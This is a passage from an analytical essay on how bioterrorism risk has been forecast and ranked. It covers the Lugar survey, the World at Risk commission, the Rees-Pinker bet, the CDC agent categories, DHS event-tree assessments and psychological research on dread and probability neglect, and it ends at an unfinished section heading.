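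Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, so he is not to blame for how others used it. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and mid-2023, and only 14 of them criticised its methods or results outright. They also found that none of the attacks in the survey had happened since 2005.

### "More likely than not" by 2013

In December 2008, a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction published *World at Risk*, the report Furedi took as an example of precautionary logic. The commission said that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon by the end of 2013, and that a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. This was a real forecast, with a probability above 50 percent and a deadline. It was especially bold because, as Leitenberg notes, the commission accepted intelligence estimates of the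 "current rudimentary nature" of terrorists' abilities in biological weapons.

Mauroni checked in the first week of January 2014. He found no attack in the United States or anywhere else, only numerous hoaxes with harmless white powder and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant toxin. He made one exception, for the FBI's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which includes explosives and any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material. After two brothers attacked the Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs in April 2013, federal prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction. Under that definition, the commission's forecast came true eight months before its deadline. Nobody reads *World at Risk* as a forecast of such bombs, but a forecaster who leaves the event undefined can use a broad definition to claim success.

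Clinton's forecast is harder to judge. He expected an attack on an American city within five years, and two years later somebody mailed anthrax to offices in New York and Washington. He was right if that counts as an attack on a city, but probably wrong if he meant the kind of attack he was spending $2.8 billion to prepare for.

### A bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him on a website for long-range wagers, with the money going to charity. Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. This argument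 is about ability and gives little indication of how many of those people would want to cause a disaster or be careless enough to cause one by accident.

Rees's bet with Pinker gives a date, a scale and a period, which is far more than Cohen or Frist gave, but it doesn't give a probability. The rules of the Long Bets website fix the odds at evens and allow only a win or a loss. Someone could take Rees's side whether they thought the chance was 51 percent or were certain, and Pinker could have thought it was 49 percent or one in a million.

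In 2020 the Long Now Foundation, the website's parent organisation, reviewed the bet in *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* and reported that no such event had happened so far. Covid-19 then killed well over a million people that year. The scale and the date were no longer in doubt, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, when *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) appeared under a headline about whether it was time to decide a winner.

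Pinker and Rees had not foreseen an event whose cause nobody could agree on. *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) explains that they settled their "too-vague-to-settle bet" by borrowing a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Wuhan wager* (Ridley, 2024) gives the terms they agreed in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The list included China's agency and one British agency that had ceased to exist. Metaculus forecasters gave this about a 1 percent chance. The site resolved the question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), as "No", so Pinker won.

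By then neither man was sure that the right side had won. Ridley, who thinks that Rees deserved to win, asked them both what they believed. Rees said that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who had won the bet, put the probability that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic at 0.6, though he remained uncertain. The bet was settled by what agencies were willing to say, because nobody could establish what had happened in Wuhan. If Rees had won, it would have been on "bioerror", which would have shown nothing about terrorists.

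Two other Metaculus questions show how much one adjective can change a forecast. Anthony (2018), in *Pandemic series*, asked users for the chance of a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025, and the median of 132 answers was 50 percent. For a "devastating" attack by the same date, the median of 131 answers was 15 percent. The two figures don't conflict, since every devastating attack is also significant. But a reader who sees only the first figure, without its adjective, and reads it as the risk of catastrophe will overstate the forecast more than threefold.

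### Scoring a quiet decade

We can score forecasts like these by the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose ten years pass without an attack. Forecasters who had put the chance of an attack in that decade at 2, 20 and 50 percent gave probabilities of 98, 80 and 50 percent to there being none. The ratio of two of these probabilities measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster over the other. The decade without an attack favours the 2 percent forecaster over the 20 percent forecaster by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, and over the 50 percent forecaster by about 2 to 1.

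Ten quiet years are weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Somebody who began by trusting the first two forecasters equally should end the decade favouring the 2 percent forecaster by only 55 to 45. It would take about 150 quiet years for the evidence to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the 20 percent forecaster by 10 to 1, more than cancelling eleven quiet decades.

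The forecasts from the years after 2001 come out as follows, if one takes the events in their ordinary sense.

| Forecast | Deadline | Chance of an attack | Chance it gave to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts, median, biological attack | 2010 | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Lugar's experts, median, biological attack | 2015 | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Lugar's experts, mean, biological attack | 2015 | 32.6 percent | 67 percent |
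| *World at Risk*, any weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Above 50 percent | Below 50 percent |
| Frist, "inevitable" biological attack | January 2015 | Near 100 percent | Near zero |

Frist was wrong, unless he would have counted a failed attempt with ricin. One quiet decade can refute only a forecast of certainty. The commission did badly but was not refuted, because a person who says 51 percent should expect to be wrong almost half the time. The median forecast from Lugar's experts did respectably. These rows are not separate tests because they cover much the same quiet years, so three wrong forecasts by the same person about those years count as one mistake.

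Booker and colleagues are harsher about the survey. For each possible answer, they calculate the chance that four consecutive five-year periods would pass without an attack. The chance is 81 percent if the expert's answer was about 5 percent, 52 percent if it was about 15 percent, and 4 percent if it was about 55 percent. They conclude that the vast majority should have answered no higher than 10 percent. But an expert who said 15 percent gave a better than even chance to what happened, so that forecast can hardly be called a failure. The years without an attack are strong evidence only against answers of 50 percent and above, and even then one has to assume that those experts would have given the same answer in 2010, 2015 and 2020, when they were not asked. The reanalysis contains better evidence of how little one can learn from years without an attack. When Booker and colleagues, purely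 as an illustration, combined the experts' answers on a nuclear attack with the fact that none had occurred, the average five-year probability fell only from 16.4 to 12.8 percent.

The outcome alone can't show whether the high forecasts were good or bad, or that a forecast of 2 percent was better. Critics have to look at how the forecasters reached their numbers, including whether experts on a threat tend to exaggerate it. Defenders can't keep forecasting 50 percent for every five-year period without taking the quiet periods into account. After four quiet periods, the evidence favours a forecast of 2 percent per period over one of 50 percent by about 15 to 1.

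Forecasters could learn faster by predicting things that happen more often than catastrophes, such as the number of groups that try to develop biological weapons. Leitenberg counts only four significant attempts by non-state actors to develop or use biological agents: the Oregon cult in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda before 2002, and the anthrax letters. By 2009 he knew of no public sign that any other international terrorist group had started such work. If the commission had said in 2008 how many groups it expected to start a programme within five years, readers could have compared that number with the arrests and seizures that followed, though they would have missed any group that kept its work secret.

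## Ranking biological threats by their consequences

A government buying vaccines can't wait for more evidence before deciding which diseases to buy them for. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to make that decision without knowing which disease an attacker would choose. Its staff ranked diseases by how much harm an attack would do, without considering how likely an attack was.

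Ranking threats without considering likelihood gives the same order as treating them all as equally likely. Suppose an attack with one disease would kill ten times as many people as an attack with another. The deadlier disease ranks first, and it should, unless an attack with the other is more than ten times as likely. A ranking by consequence can therefore be correct even when likelihoods are poorly known, as long as the threats differ more in harm than in likelihood.

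### Preparing for an attack without predicting it

A planning scenario is an imagined event that people prepare for, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A forecast is wrong if the event never happens, but a planning scenario is still useful if the preparations help in other emergencies. For example, a hospital that rehearses for a coach crash with 50 casualties isn't predicting one, and the rehearsal was worthwhile if it helps the staff when a factory roof collapses.

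In *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, Danzig (2003), who had been Clinton's secretary of the navy, complained that microbiologists, police officers, physicists and hospital administrators each had their own picture of the problem. He wanted every federal agency to prepare for the same four cases: an anthrax attack, a smallpox attack, botulinum toxin in drinks, and foot-and-mouth disease among farm animals. The cases were "only a means to an end", which was to build the agencies' abilities. Plague, for example, is contagious like smallpox and bacterial like anthrax, so a country ready for those two would have most of what it needed against plague. To keep agencies from preparing only for the four cases, Danzig proposed a "Case 5 Committee" of scientists and intelligence officers, who would review new threats at least twice a year and change the cases when necessary.

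None of this requires knowing the probability of an attack. But Danzig also made what he called his "strongest assertion", that most attacks in the near future were likely to be versions of his four cases, often lesser ones. This forecasts what an attack would be like if one came. He needed this forecast because practising for four cases that resembled no likely attack would waste time. Yet he admitted that the country had almost no experience of such attacks.

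Likelihood also matters when somebody has to use the equipment. Danzig imagines a detector that samples a city's air every hour and is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the city suffers one five-hour attack a year, the alarm will sound for about five hours because of the attack and about 88 because of errors. If an attack comes once a century, there will be almost 8,800 hours of false alarm for each attack. Engineers can use the planning case to work out what the detector has to find, but a mayor who hears the alarm and must decide whether to evacuate also needs to know how rare attacks are.

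Six years later, Danzig (2009) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* that "no sound calculation can be made" of whether anyone would use biological weapons effectively within a decade, a year or a month. He correctly warned that this uncertainty "should not be equated with improbability". But in the same paragraph he wrote that the spread of bioterrorism among terrorists "seems more likely than not". Like Cohen's "when, not if", this prediction has no deadline.

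### How the CDC sorted diseases

Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002) describe in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* how the CDC drew up its ranking of diseases, which is still in use.

1. In June 1999 specialists in infectious disease, public health, intelligence and law enforcement went through existing lists of possible biological weapons and picked those they thought most threatening to civilians. Participants with security clearance also read intelligence about suspected threats.
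2. They judged each one by four criteria: the illness and death it would cause, how widely an attacker could spread it, how much public fear and disorder it would create, and how much special preparation health services would need.
3. After the meeting, CDC staff looked for objective measures of each criterion and scored the diseases with up to three plus signs.
4. The staff then sorted the diseases into Categories A, B and C on an overall view of the scores.

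Smallpox, for example, scores higher than brucellosis for its effect on public health because it kills about 30 percent of untreated patients, while brucellosis kills at most 2 percent. Category A, the highest priority, consists of smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Rotz and colleagues don't say that the staff added up the plus signs, but every disease in Category A has at least ten and no disease in Category B has more than nine.

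Rotz and colleagues say that likelihood "could not be considered" because the experts had no information about whether an attacker would prefer one disease to another. Likelihood may still have influenced the ranking informally. In the first step, some participants had read intelligence about who might be planning attacks and of what kind. In the second, the criterion about spread covers how easily someone could produce the agent, and an attacker is less likely to use a weapon that is hard to make. The decision to concentrate on large attacks, however, rests on possibility. Rotz and colleagues accept that small attacks may be more likely, but say that health agencies must prepare for the "still-possible large-scale incident".

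The categories also depend on more than deaths. One Category B disease scores at least as high as one Category A disease for illness, death and spread, and ranks lower only because the public fears it less and it needs less special preparation. Rotz and colleagues expected smallpox to lose points once the government had enough vaccine, even though the disease would be just as deadly. The ranking therefore reflects what health officials need to prepare more than which weapons are likely to be used.

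Later writers have mistakenly read the CDC's ranking as accounting for likelihood. *Recent Trends in Protective Textiles against Biological Threats*, a 2022 review, lists "the probability of use" among the CDC's criteria. Readers who believe this will see no reason to ask how likely an attack is. The European Union's formula, which *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* sets out, also has no term for the chance of an attack. It combines scores for how deadly and contagious a disease is, what treatments exist and how easily someone could produce the agent.

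### What counts as a material threat

The CDC's categories guide preparation but don't release any money. Under Project BioShield, a 2004 programme to buy medicines against weapons of mass destruction, the government must make a "material threat determination" before buying anything. Under the US Code (2010), the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the health secretary and others, assesses current and emerging threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and determines which of them "present a material threat against the United States population". Only then can the health department decide that a drug or vaccine against one of these agents is a priority and buy it. The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats* reports that the first four determinations covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and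 radiological and nuclear devices. Three of these were also among Danzig's planning cases.

At the first step, officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may well ask how probable a threat is. But the law doesn't set a minimum probability, and the determination is a yes or a no. One agent could be a hundred times less likely than another to be used in an attack and still receive the same yes. Whether probability affects the decision therefore depends on how DHS assesses threats.

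### An event tree

In 2006 DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which did use probabilities. It covered 28 agents, and dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to take each step towards an attack, such as choosing a target and a disease. DHS combined the estimates in an event tree, a diagram engineers developed to analyse accidents such as those at nuclear reactors. The tree starts with one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole sequence.

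Here is a very small tree for two diseases, with invented figures.

| Step | Severe disease | Milder disease |
|---|---|---|
| A group decides to attack this year | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| It chooses this disease | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| It manages to obtain it | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| The attack succeeds | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance of the whole path | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
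| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average deaths a year | 1 | 2 |

A planner who ranks by consequence would put the severe disease first. The tree ranks the milder one first, because an attack with it is 20 times as likely and only a tenth as deadly. If the experts had said the group was equally likely to choose either disease, the severe disease would cause an average of 2.5 deaths a year and the milder one 1.25, which would reverse the tree's order. The tree's ranking therefore depends on the experts' guess about which disease the group would choose.

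### Attackers who respond to the defence

At DHS's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. Five members of its committee summarised their objections in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They found mathematical errors, and epidemic models so detailed that they required data nobody had, which gave "an illusion regarding the precision of the results". Their main complaint was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as if they were natural events like earthquakes, when terrorists may deliberately choose the most vulnerable targets.

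They illustrate this with the September 11 attacks. Before 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and to it using airliners as its weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than the complaint, because small probabilities for individual plans mislead only readers who don't add up the risk across plans. If a group is certain to carry out one of a thousand equally attractive plans, each of which would kill 3,000 people, each plan accounts for only three deaths on average, but together they account for all 3,000.

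In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) defended its method, saying that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities, and that a simpler scoring method had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. It also criticized the committee's alternative models, in which the terrorist picks the most damaging option. DHS called this "worst-case based planning" because the models assumed that terrorists could predict the results of an attack better than the US government could. The same objection applies to ranking by consequence if anyone assumes that attackers will choose the top-ranked threats. Danzig himself thought that most terrorists avoid risk, copy one another and would rather use explosives.

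Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed its argument with the risk analyst Tony Cox. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender may be ready for, and the bottom two, which are probably too difficult. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking turns out wrong because he saw it. Another attacker, unsure what would work, attempts whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out right.

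Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. A defender using a standard analysis predicts plan B and defends only against that.

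But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. Six times in ten he learns that it would and uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which the defender has left open. The expected deaths are then as follows.

| Defence | Attacker can't check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything against plan B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Money divided between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

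The best defence depends on what the attacker will know, and the defender may have no way of finding that out. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender does know, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that means dividing the money, which has a worst-case expected loss of 144,000 rather than 180,000. They accept that the standard answer is right when the attacker can't learn much. DHS claims that experts can allow for what terrorists know, but Brown and Cox reply that trying to do so may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the experts don't.

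Their argument is a good reason to distrust fixed probabilities for an attacker's choices, but it doesn't justify ranking threats by consequence. A public list of priorities can also show an attacker where defences will be weak. Danzig's approach works better against an attacker who adapts, to the extent that the same hospitals and vaccination teams are useful whichever disease he chooses.

### Models that nobody can check

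JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, was sceptical of any attempt to predict such attacks. Its report *Rare Events* (2009) states that "it is simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have not occurred. Validating a model means comparing its predictions with what happens, and there is no catastrophic biological attack to compare them with. Human behaviour is also harder to model than physical processes, and adversaries change their plans in response to the defender's.

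JASON didn't reject all modelling. Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, notes an exception for cases where small, frequent events are related to large, rare ones. Geologists, for example, can estimate the rate of great earthquakes from the many small ones. There is little bioterrorism data to extrapolate from beyond the four attempts that Leitenberg counted. JASON recommended working on smaller pieces of the problem that can be tested. For biological attacks, these might include how quickly a laboratory identifies a disease or how often a detector gives a false alarm, but not whether a group will decide to attack.

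This partly supports the CDC's refusal to invent likelihoods. But ranking by consequence requires estimates of how many people would fall ill, and the epidemic models that DHS used had no data for some of their inputs. The CDC's plus-sign ratings at least don't imply precision.

### The comparison with ordinary disease

Milton Leitenberg and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, object that ranking by consequence can't compare a biological attack with ordinary disease. A health secretary can use the CDC's method to rank smallpox above brucellosis, but not to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on smallpox or influenza. Suppose that influenza kills 10,000 people in a country every year and a biological attack would kill 100,000. If an attack comes once in ten years, the two kill equally many people on average, and if it comes once in a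 thousand years, influenza kills a hundred times as many. An official who ignores likelihood would rate the attack ten times worse in both cases.

Defenders of preparedness have a partial answer, because some of the spending protects against both attacks and natural disease. Danzig pointed out that mass vaccination and emergency-room procedures developed for smallpox would help with any contagious disease, and the CDC planned to meet Category C threats by improving detection of all kinds of unexplained illness. But a stockpile of anthrax vaccine is of little use against influenza. Danzig also argued that an attacker could strike one city after another until the government could no longer cope, which no flu season does. That is a reason to count an attack as worse than its death toll, but the official still has to ask how often attacks would happen.

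With these figures, the official only has to judge whether an attack that kills 100,000 people is likely to happen more than once a decade, which doesn't require the precise probability that JASON thought nobody could check. No terrorist group has ever carried out an attack on that scale, so a cautious official could answer no, unless something had recently made such attacks much easier.

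## Dread and the neglect of probability

The experts who drew up the CDC's ranking deliberately left out likelihood but counted how much fear each disease would cause. Psychologists have studied both subjects since the 1970s and found that some dangers frighten people far more than one would expect from their death tolls, and that frightened people respond only weakly to how likely a danger is. These findings may explain why so many people accepted warnings of bioterrorism that gave no probability, though some of the experiments support a narrower conclusion.

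### What Slovic measured

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on 18 scales. These included whether people chose to expose themselves to the hazard, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether its effects were delayed. Slovic reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). The team had more than 50,000 ratings, and many of the scales overlapped. For example, hazards that people rated as uncontrollable were usually rated as catastrophic too. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings which rise and fall together, to reduce the scales to a few factors.

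The most important factor was *dread risk*. A hazard scores high on this factor if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Another factor, *unknown risk*, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unknown risk made much less difference.

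In one survey, most laypeople ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 technologies and activities, while experts ranked it twentieth. Students ranked swimming last, although the experts thought it fairly dangerous. But Slovic also reported that laypeople's estimates of how many deaths a hazard caused each year were roughly similar to the technical estimates. Laypeople therefore seem to have meant something broader by "risk" than the experts did, and their high ratings of nuclear power were not simply a mistake about how many people it killed.

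### Why biological weapons arouse dread

Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar then at Harvard, applied these findings to weapons of mass destruction in *The Ultimate Terrorists* (1999). She listed features that cause disproportionate fear, such as involuntary exposure, invisible or delayed effects and the possibility of a global catastrophe, and argued that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have all of them. A person who has breathed in a germ may not know it for days, and doctors may struggle to tell an attack from a natural outbreak. Her list combines Slovic's two factors. The invisible and delayed effects of germs belong to the unknown factor, which raised people's ratings of risk less than the dread factor did.

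Stern also thought people have a special horror of poison. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, had expected the bomb to kill by blast and heat. He was distressed to learn how many Japanese victims had radiation poisoning, though conventional fire-bombing had killed many more civilians. Stern attributed such reactions to a "gut-level fear" of these weapons and a desire to remove the danger completely, whatever the cost.

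Stern (2002) thought that fear of biological weapons had influenced the law. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which restricted access to certain pathogens, within weeks of the September 11 attacks. In *Dreaded Risks and the Control of Biological Weapons*, she argued that this haste had "precluded careful balancing of competing interests". The restrictions might make doctors and scientists unwilling or unable to work with these pathogens, which would leave the country less prepared for an attack and slow research on infectious disease. Officials who consider only the risk of a scientist stealing a pathogen will overlook these harms.

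It is harder to show that dread caused the haste. Stern and Wiener give other reasons for the government's approach after 2001, including the difficulty of deterring suicide attackers and the vividness of an attack that had just happened. Any of these could have hurried Congress, and the anthrax letters were arriving while it debated.

### Fear, error and neglect

Suppose an official tells a woman that the chance of a smallpox attack on her city this year is 1 in 10,000. She might be terrified, more than other people would be, and still believe the figure and act on it sensibly. She might misjudge the probability, believing after watching a film about smallpox that it is really 1 in 100. Or she might believe the official's figure but ignore it, paying as much for protection as she would have paid at 1 in 100.

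In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people feel strong emotions they "focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". He doesn't object to people paying a lot for safety, since someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 may just dislike risk. But if she would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, the hundredfold drop in probability hasn't affected how much she will pay.

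Despite the term "probability neglect", Sunstein says that large differences in probability often do affect people, but far less than they should. He also thinks people are more attentive to probability when they can see what they lose by being cautious, so he expects frequent flyers to pay less than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster.

His essay quotes a newspaper story of 2 October 2001 about Americans who were buying gas masks and rushing to get Cipro, an antibiotic that works against anthrax. Most experts thought the drug unnecessary. The first anthrax case became public two days later, but only 22 people in the whole country fell ill, so almost nobody who had bought Cipro needed it. One can't tell from the buyers' behaviour whether they neglected the probability, thought it was high, or decided that a cheap drug was worth having against a small chance of a fatal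 disease.

### What people pay to avoid an electric shock

Researchers can separate these explanations by telling people the probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee did this in a 2001 study that Sunstein relies on. They asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", or of losing $20, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were as follows.

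| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1 to 99 percent, people offered 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of it should be worth about ten cents, but people offered $7, or 70 times that. They also offered too much to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money, but only by a factor of five.

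Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later reported similar results. In one experiment, they asked students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. According to Reason's *Fear Factor*, students who had read an emotional account of cancer offered four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk as those who had not. The account may have taught them how bad cancer is, so this difference alone doesn't show neglect. Much better evidence is that students who read a vivid description offered no more to remove a risk ten times as large. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment for accepting a shock whether the chance was 1 percent or 100 percent.

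Later researchers have disagreed about the cause. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that the difference between money and other outcomes could explain the effect without emotion. It is easy to work out 1 percent of $20, but 1 percent of a shock has no obvious price. They found that people also paid little attention to probability when the outcome was an ordinary object that aroused little emotion. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues, however, found in 2014 that people used probabilities less when choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between gambles for equivalent sums of money. That supports the original finding, though it still compares money with a nonmonetary outcome.

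If McGraw and his colleagues are right, people would neglect the probability of a biological attack even if it didn't frighten them, because mass death has no obvious price. Calming people down would therefore not solve the problem.

The experiments also differ from real warnings because the participants knew the exact probability, whereas nobody can give the public a well-grounded probability of a biological attack. Sunstein admits in a footnote that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to concentrate on the worst case. The experiments therefore count most strongly against the reasoning of someone like Cheney, who reportedly named a figure of one percent and then proposed to ignore it. They are less relevant to a citizen who has heard only "not if but when".

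### Insurance and road deaths

A well-known 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues is often cited as evidence that people neglect probability, but it fits other explanations as well. The researchers asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for a policy that covered only terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death from any cause, which must be worth at least as much because it also pays out after a terrorist attack. Separate groups priced the two policies, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The word "terrorism" probably brought a clear picture to mind, while "any cause" did not. Participants were not told any probabilities, so the study is better evidence that people misjudge probabilities than that they ignore them. They may have underestimated the risk of ordinary crashes as much as they overestimated the risk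 of terrorism.

In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about easily imagined symptoms came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms and struggled to imagine them came to think it less likely. A thriller such as *The Cobra Event* may therefore have raised Clinton's estimate of the danger as well as his anxiety.

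After the September 11 attacks, many Americans were afraid to fly and drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years, and estimated in 2004 that about 350 extra people had died on the roads, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. In a later paper he put the extra deaths over twelve months at about 1,500.

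Other researchers found a less clear pattern. After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or in road deaths. In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues found that the rise in American road deaths after September 11 was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where more drivers in fatal crashes had also been drinking or taking drugs. They attributed the rise to stress. Stress and a switch from flying to driving may well both have contributed to the American deaths, but fear of a dreaded risk does not always lead people to choose a more dangerous way to travel.

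Gigerenzer's figures don't show that the drivers ignored probability, since nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. Sunstein describes people who admit that the risk of flying is tiny but stay at home because they expect to be anxious on the plane. They judge the chance of a crash correctly, but if they drive instead, they overlook the danger of the road.

### Experts make mistakes in both directions

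Experts may be subject to the same psychology as the public, so leaving decisions to them may not solve the problem. In 2011 Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studies biological weapons, applied that psychology to people who assess the risk of terrorism with unconventional weapons. He sorted them into optimists, such as Jenkins and Leitenberg, pessimists, such as Danzig and O'Toole, and pragmatists, among whom he put Stern. All three schools rely on the same small collection of cases but reach very different conclusions. He warned that these were simplified types and that the same person might argue like a pessimist one day and a pragmatist the next, and Stern had moved from the pessimists to the pragmatists.

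Koblentz found biases that lead experts to underestimate the risk and others that lead them to overestimate it. Schelling warned that analysts may dismiss an unfamiliar attack because they can't imagine it. Analysts who have imagined an attack in detail may instead think it likely. Koblentz thought the most damaging biases were those that make the debate itself worse. Critics can call Danzig frightened as easily as pessimists can call Leitenberg complacent, but each side still has to answer the other's evidence.

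American intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated foreign weapons programmes. Stern and Wiener list eleven occasions between 1949 and 2003 on which a programme turned out to be more advanced than analysts had thought. The agencies then greatly overestimated Iraq's. A British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence observed that the memory of past failures can cause later overestimates. Shlomo Brom, an Israeli general, gave a further reason unrelated to dread. He argued that analysts who predict disaster are treated as heroes if it happens and escape blame if it doesn't, because everyone is relieved, while analysts who wrongly predict safety may lose their jobs.

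The public can also err towards complacency. Peter Sandman (2004), a risk communication consultant, argues in *Worst Case Scenarios* that most people struggle to keep both the size of a disaster and its low probability in mind, so they focus on one. Angry or frightened people focus on the size, while apathetic people focus on the low probability and dismiss the danger. Sandman says that undecided people often take whichever side the speaker neglects. When a chemical company stresses how terrible an accident could be, its neighbours reply that one is very unlikely, and when the company stresses that an accident is unlikely, they reply that it would be terrible.

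Sandman thinks American officials ran into a version of this problem in 2002 and 2003, when they offered smallpox vaccine to health workers. The officials explained the vaccine's rare but awful side effects well, but they generally said little about what would happen to unvaccinated workers in an attack. He thinks this was a substantial reason that few workers volunteered. That is a consultant's judgement about a single campaign, and the workers may have thought an attack too unlikely to justify any side effects.

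### When dread has a good reason

Slovic thought the public's ratings reflected concerns that experts' calculations left out, such as whether a risk is fair and whether people have agreed to it. A defender of dread can argue that such calculations also leave out some of the harm of a biological attack. A contagious disease can spread far from where it started, and fear of infection can close schools and keep nurses away from hospitals. A new disease that becomes established may be impossible to eradicate. A government might therefore reasonably worry more about a hundred deaths from such a disease than about a hundred deaths on the roads.

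Some psychologists argue that it matters when people die, even if the total is the same. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people at once and another, starting on the same day, kills 100 a year for ten years. The second hazard's victims live four and a half years longer on average, and some have children in that time. Stern and Wiener suggest adding a "catastrophe premium" to the expected loss, since people seem to be more upset by one mass disaster than by the same number of separate deaths. The size of the premium depends on what people value, so an official who counts only deaths is also making a value judgement, because that sets the premium at zero.

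Counting deaths from a dreaded cause as worse than other deaths can't justify ignoring probability. The expected-loss adviser in the invented port city valued the attack at $100 billion and recommended spending $20 million a year on the programme, until the attack became a hundred times less likely. Suppose she decides that deaths from a deliberate epidemic are ten times as bad as she had assumed. The programme is then worth paying for if the annual probability of attack is above 1 in 25,000, instead of 1 in 2,500. At 1 in 100,000 she would still advise against it. To keep recommending it, she would have to count each death as at least 40 times as bad and justify that figure to the families of people who died of other causes.

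Public fear also does harm of its own. In a 2003 paper on terrorism, Sunstein argued that terrorists understand probability neglect well enough to exploit it, and that the fear they cause leads to further costs when people stop travelling or shopping. He concluded that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. Taken literally, this could justify a security measure that stops no attacks, provided it reassures enough people. But a visible measure could also increase fear by reminding people of the danger.

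## Expected loss and the probability at which a defence pays

Expected loss combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, which frightened people tend to consider separately. As in the port city example, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its loss, then adds up the results. Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of a small biological attack that would cost $1 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of a huge one that would cost $1 trillion. The small attack adds $10 million a year to the expected loss and the huge one adds $1 billion. Someone who uses probabilities can therefore still worry most about the less likely attack.

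### Deriving the break-even probability

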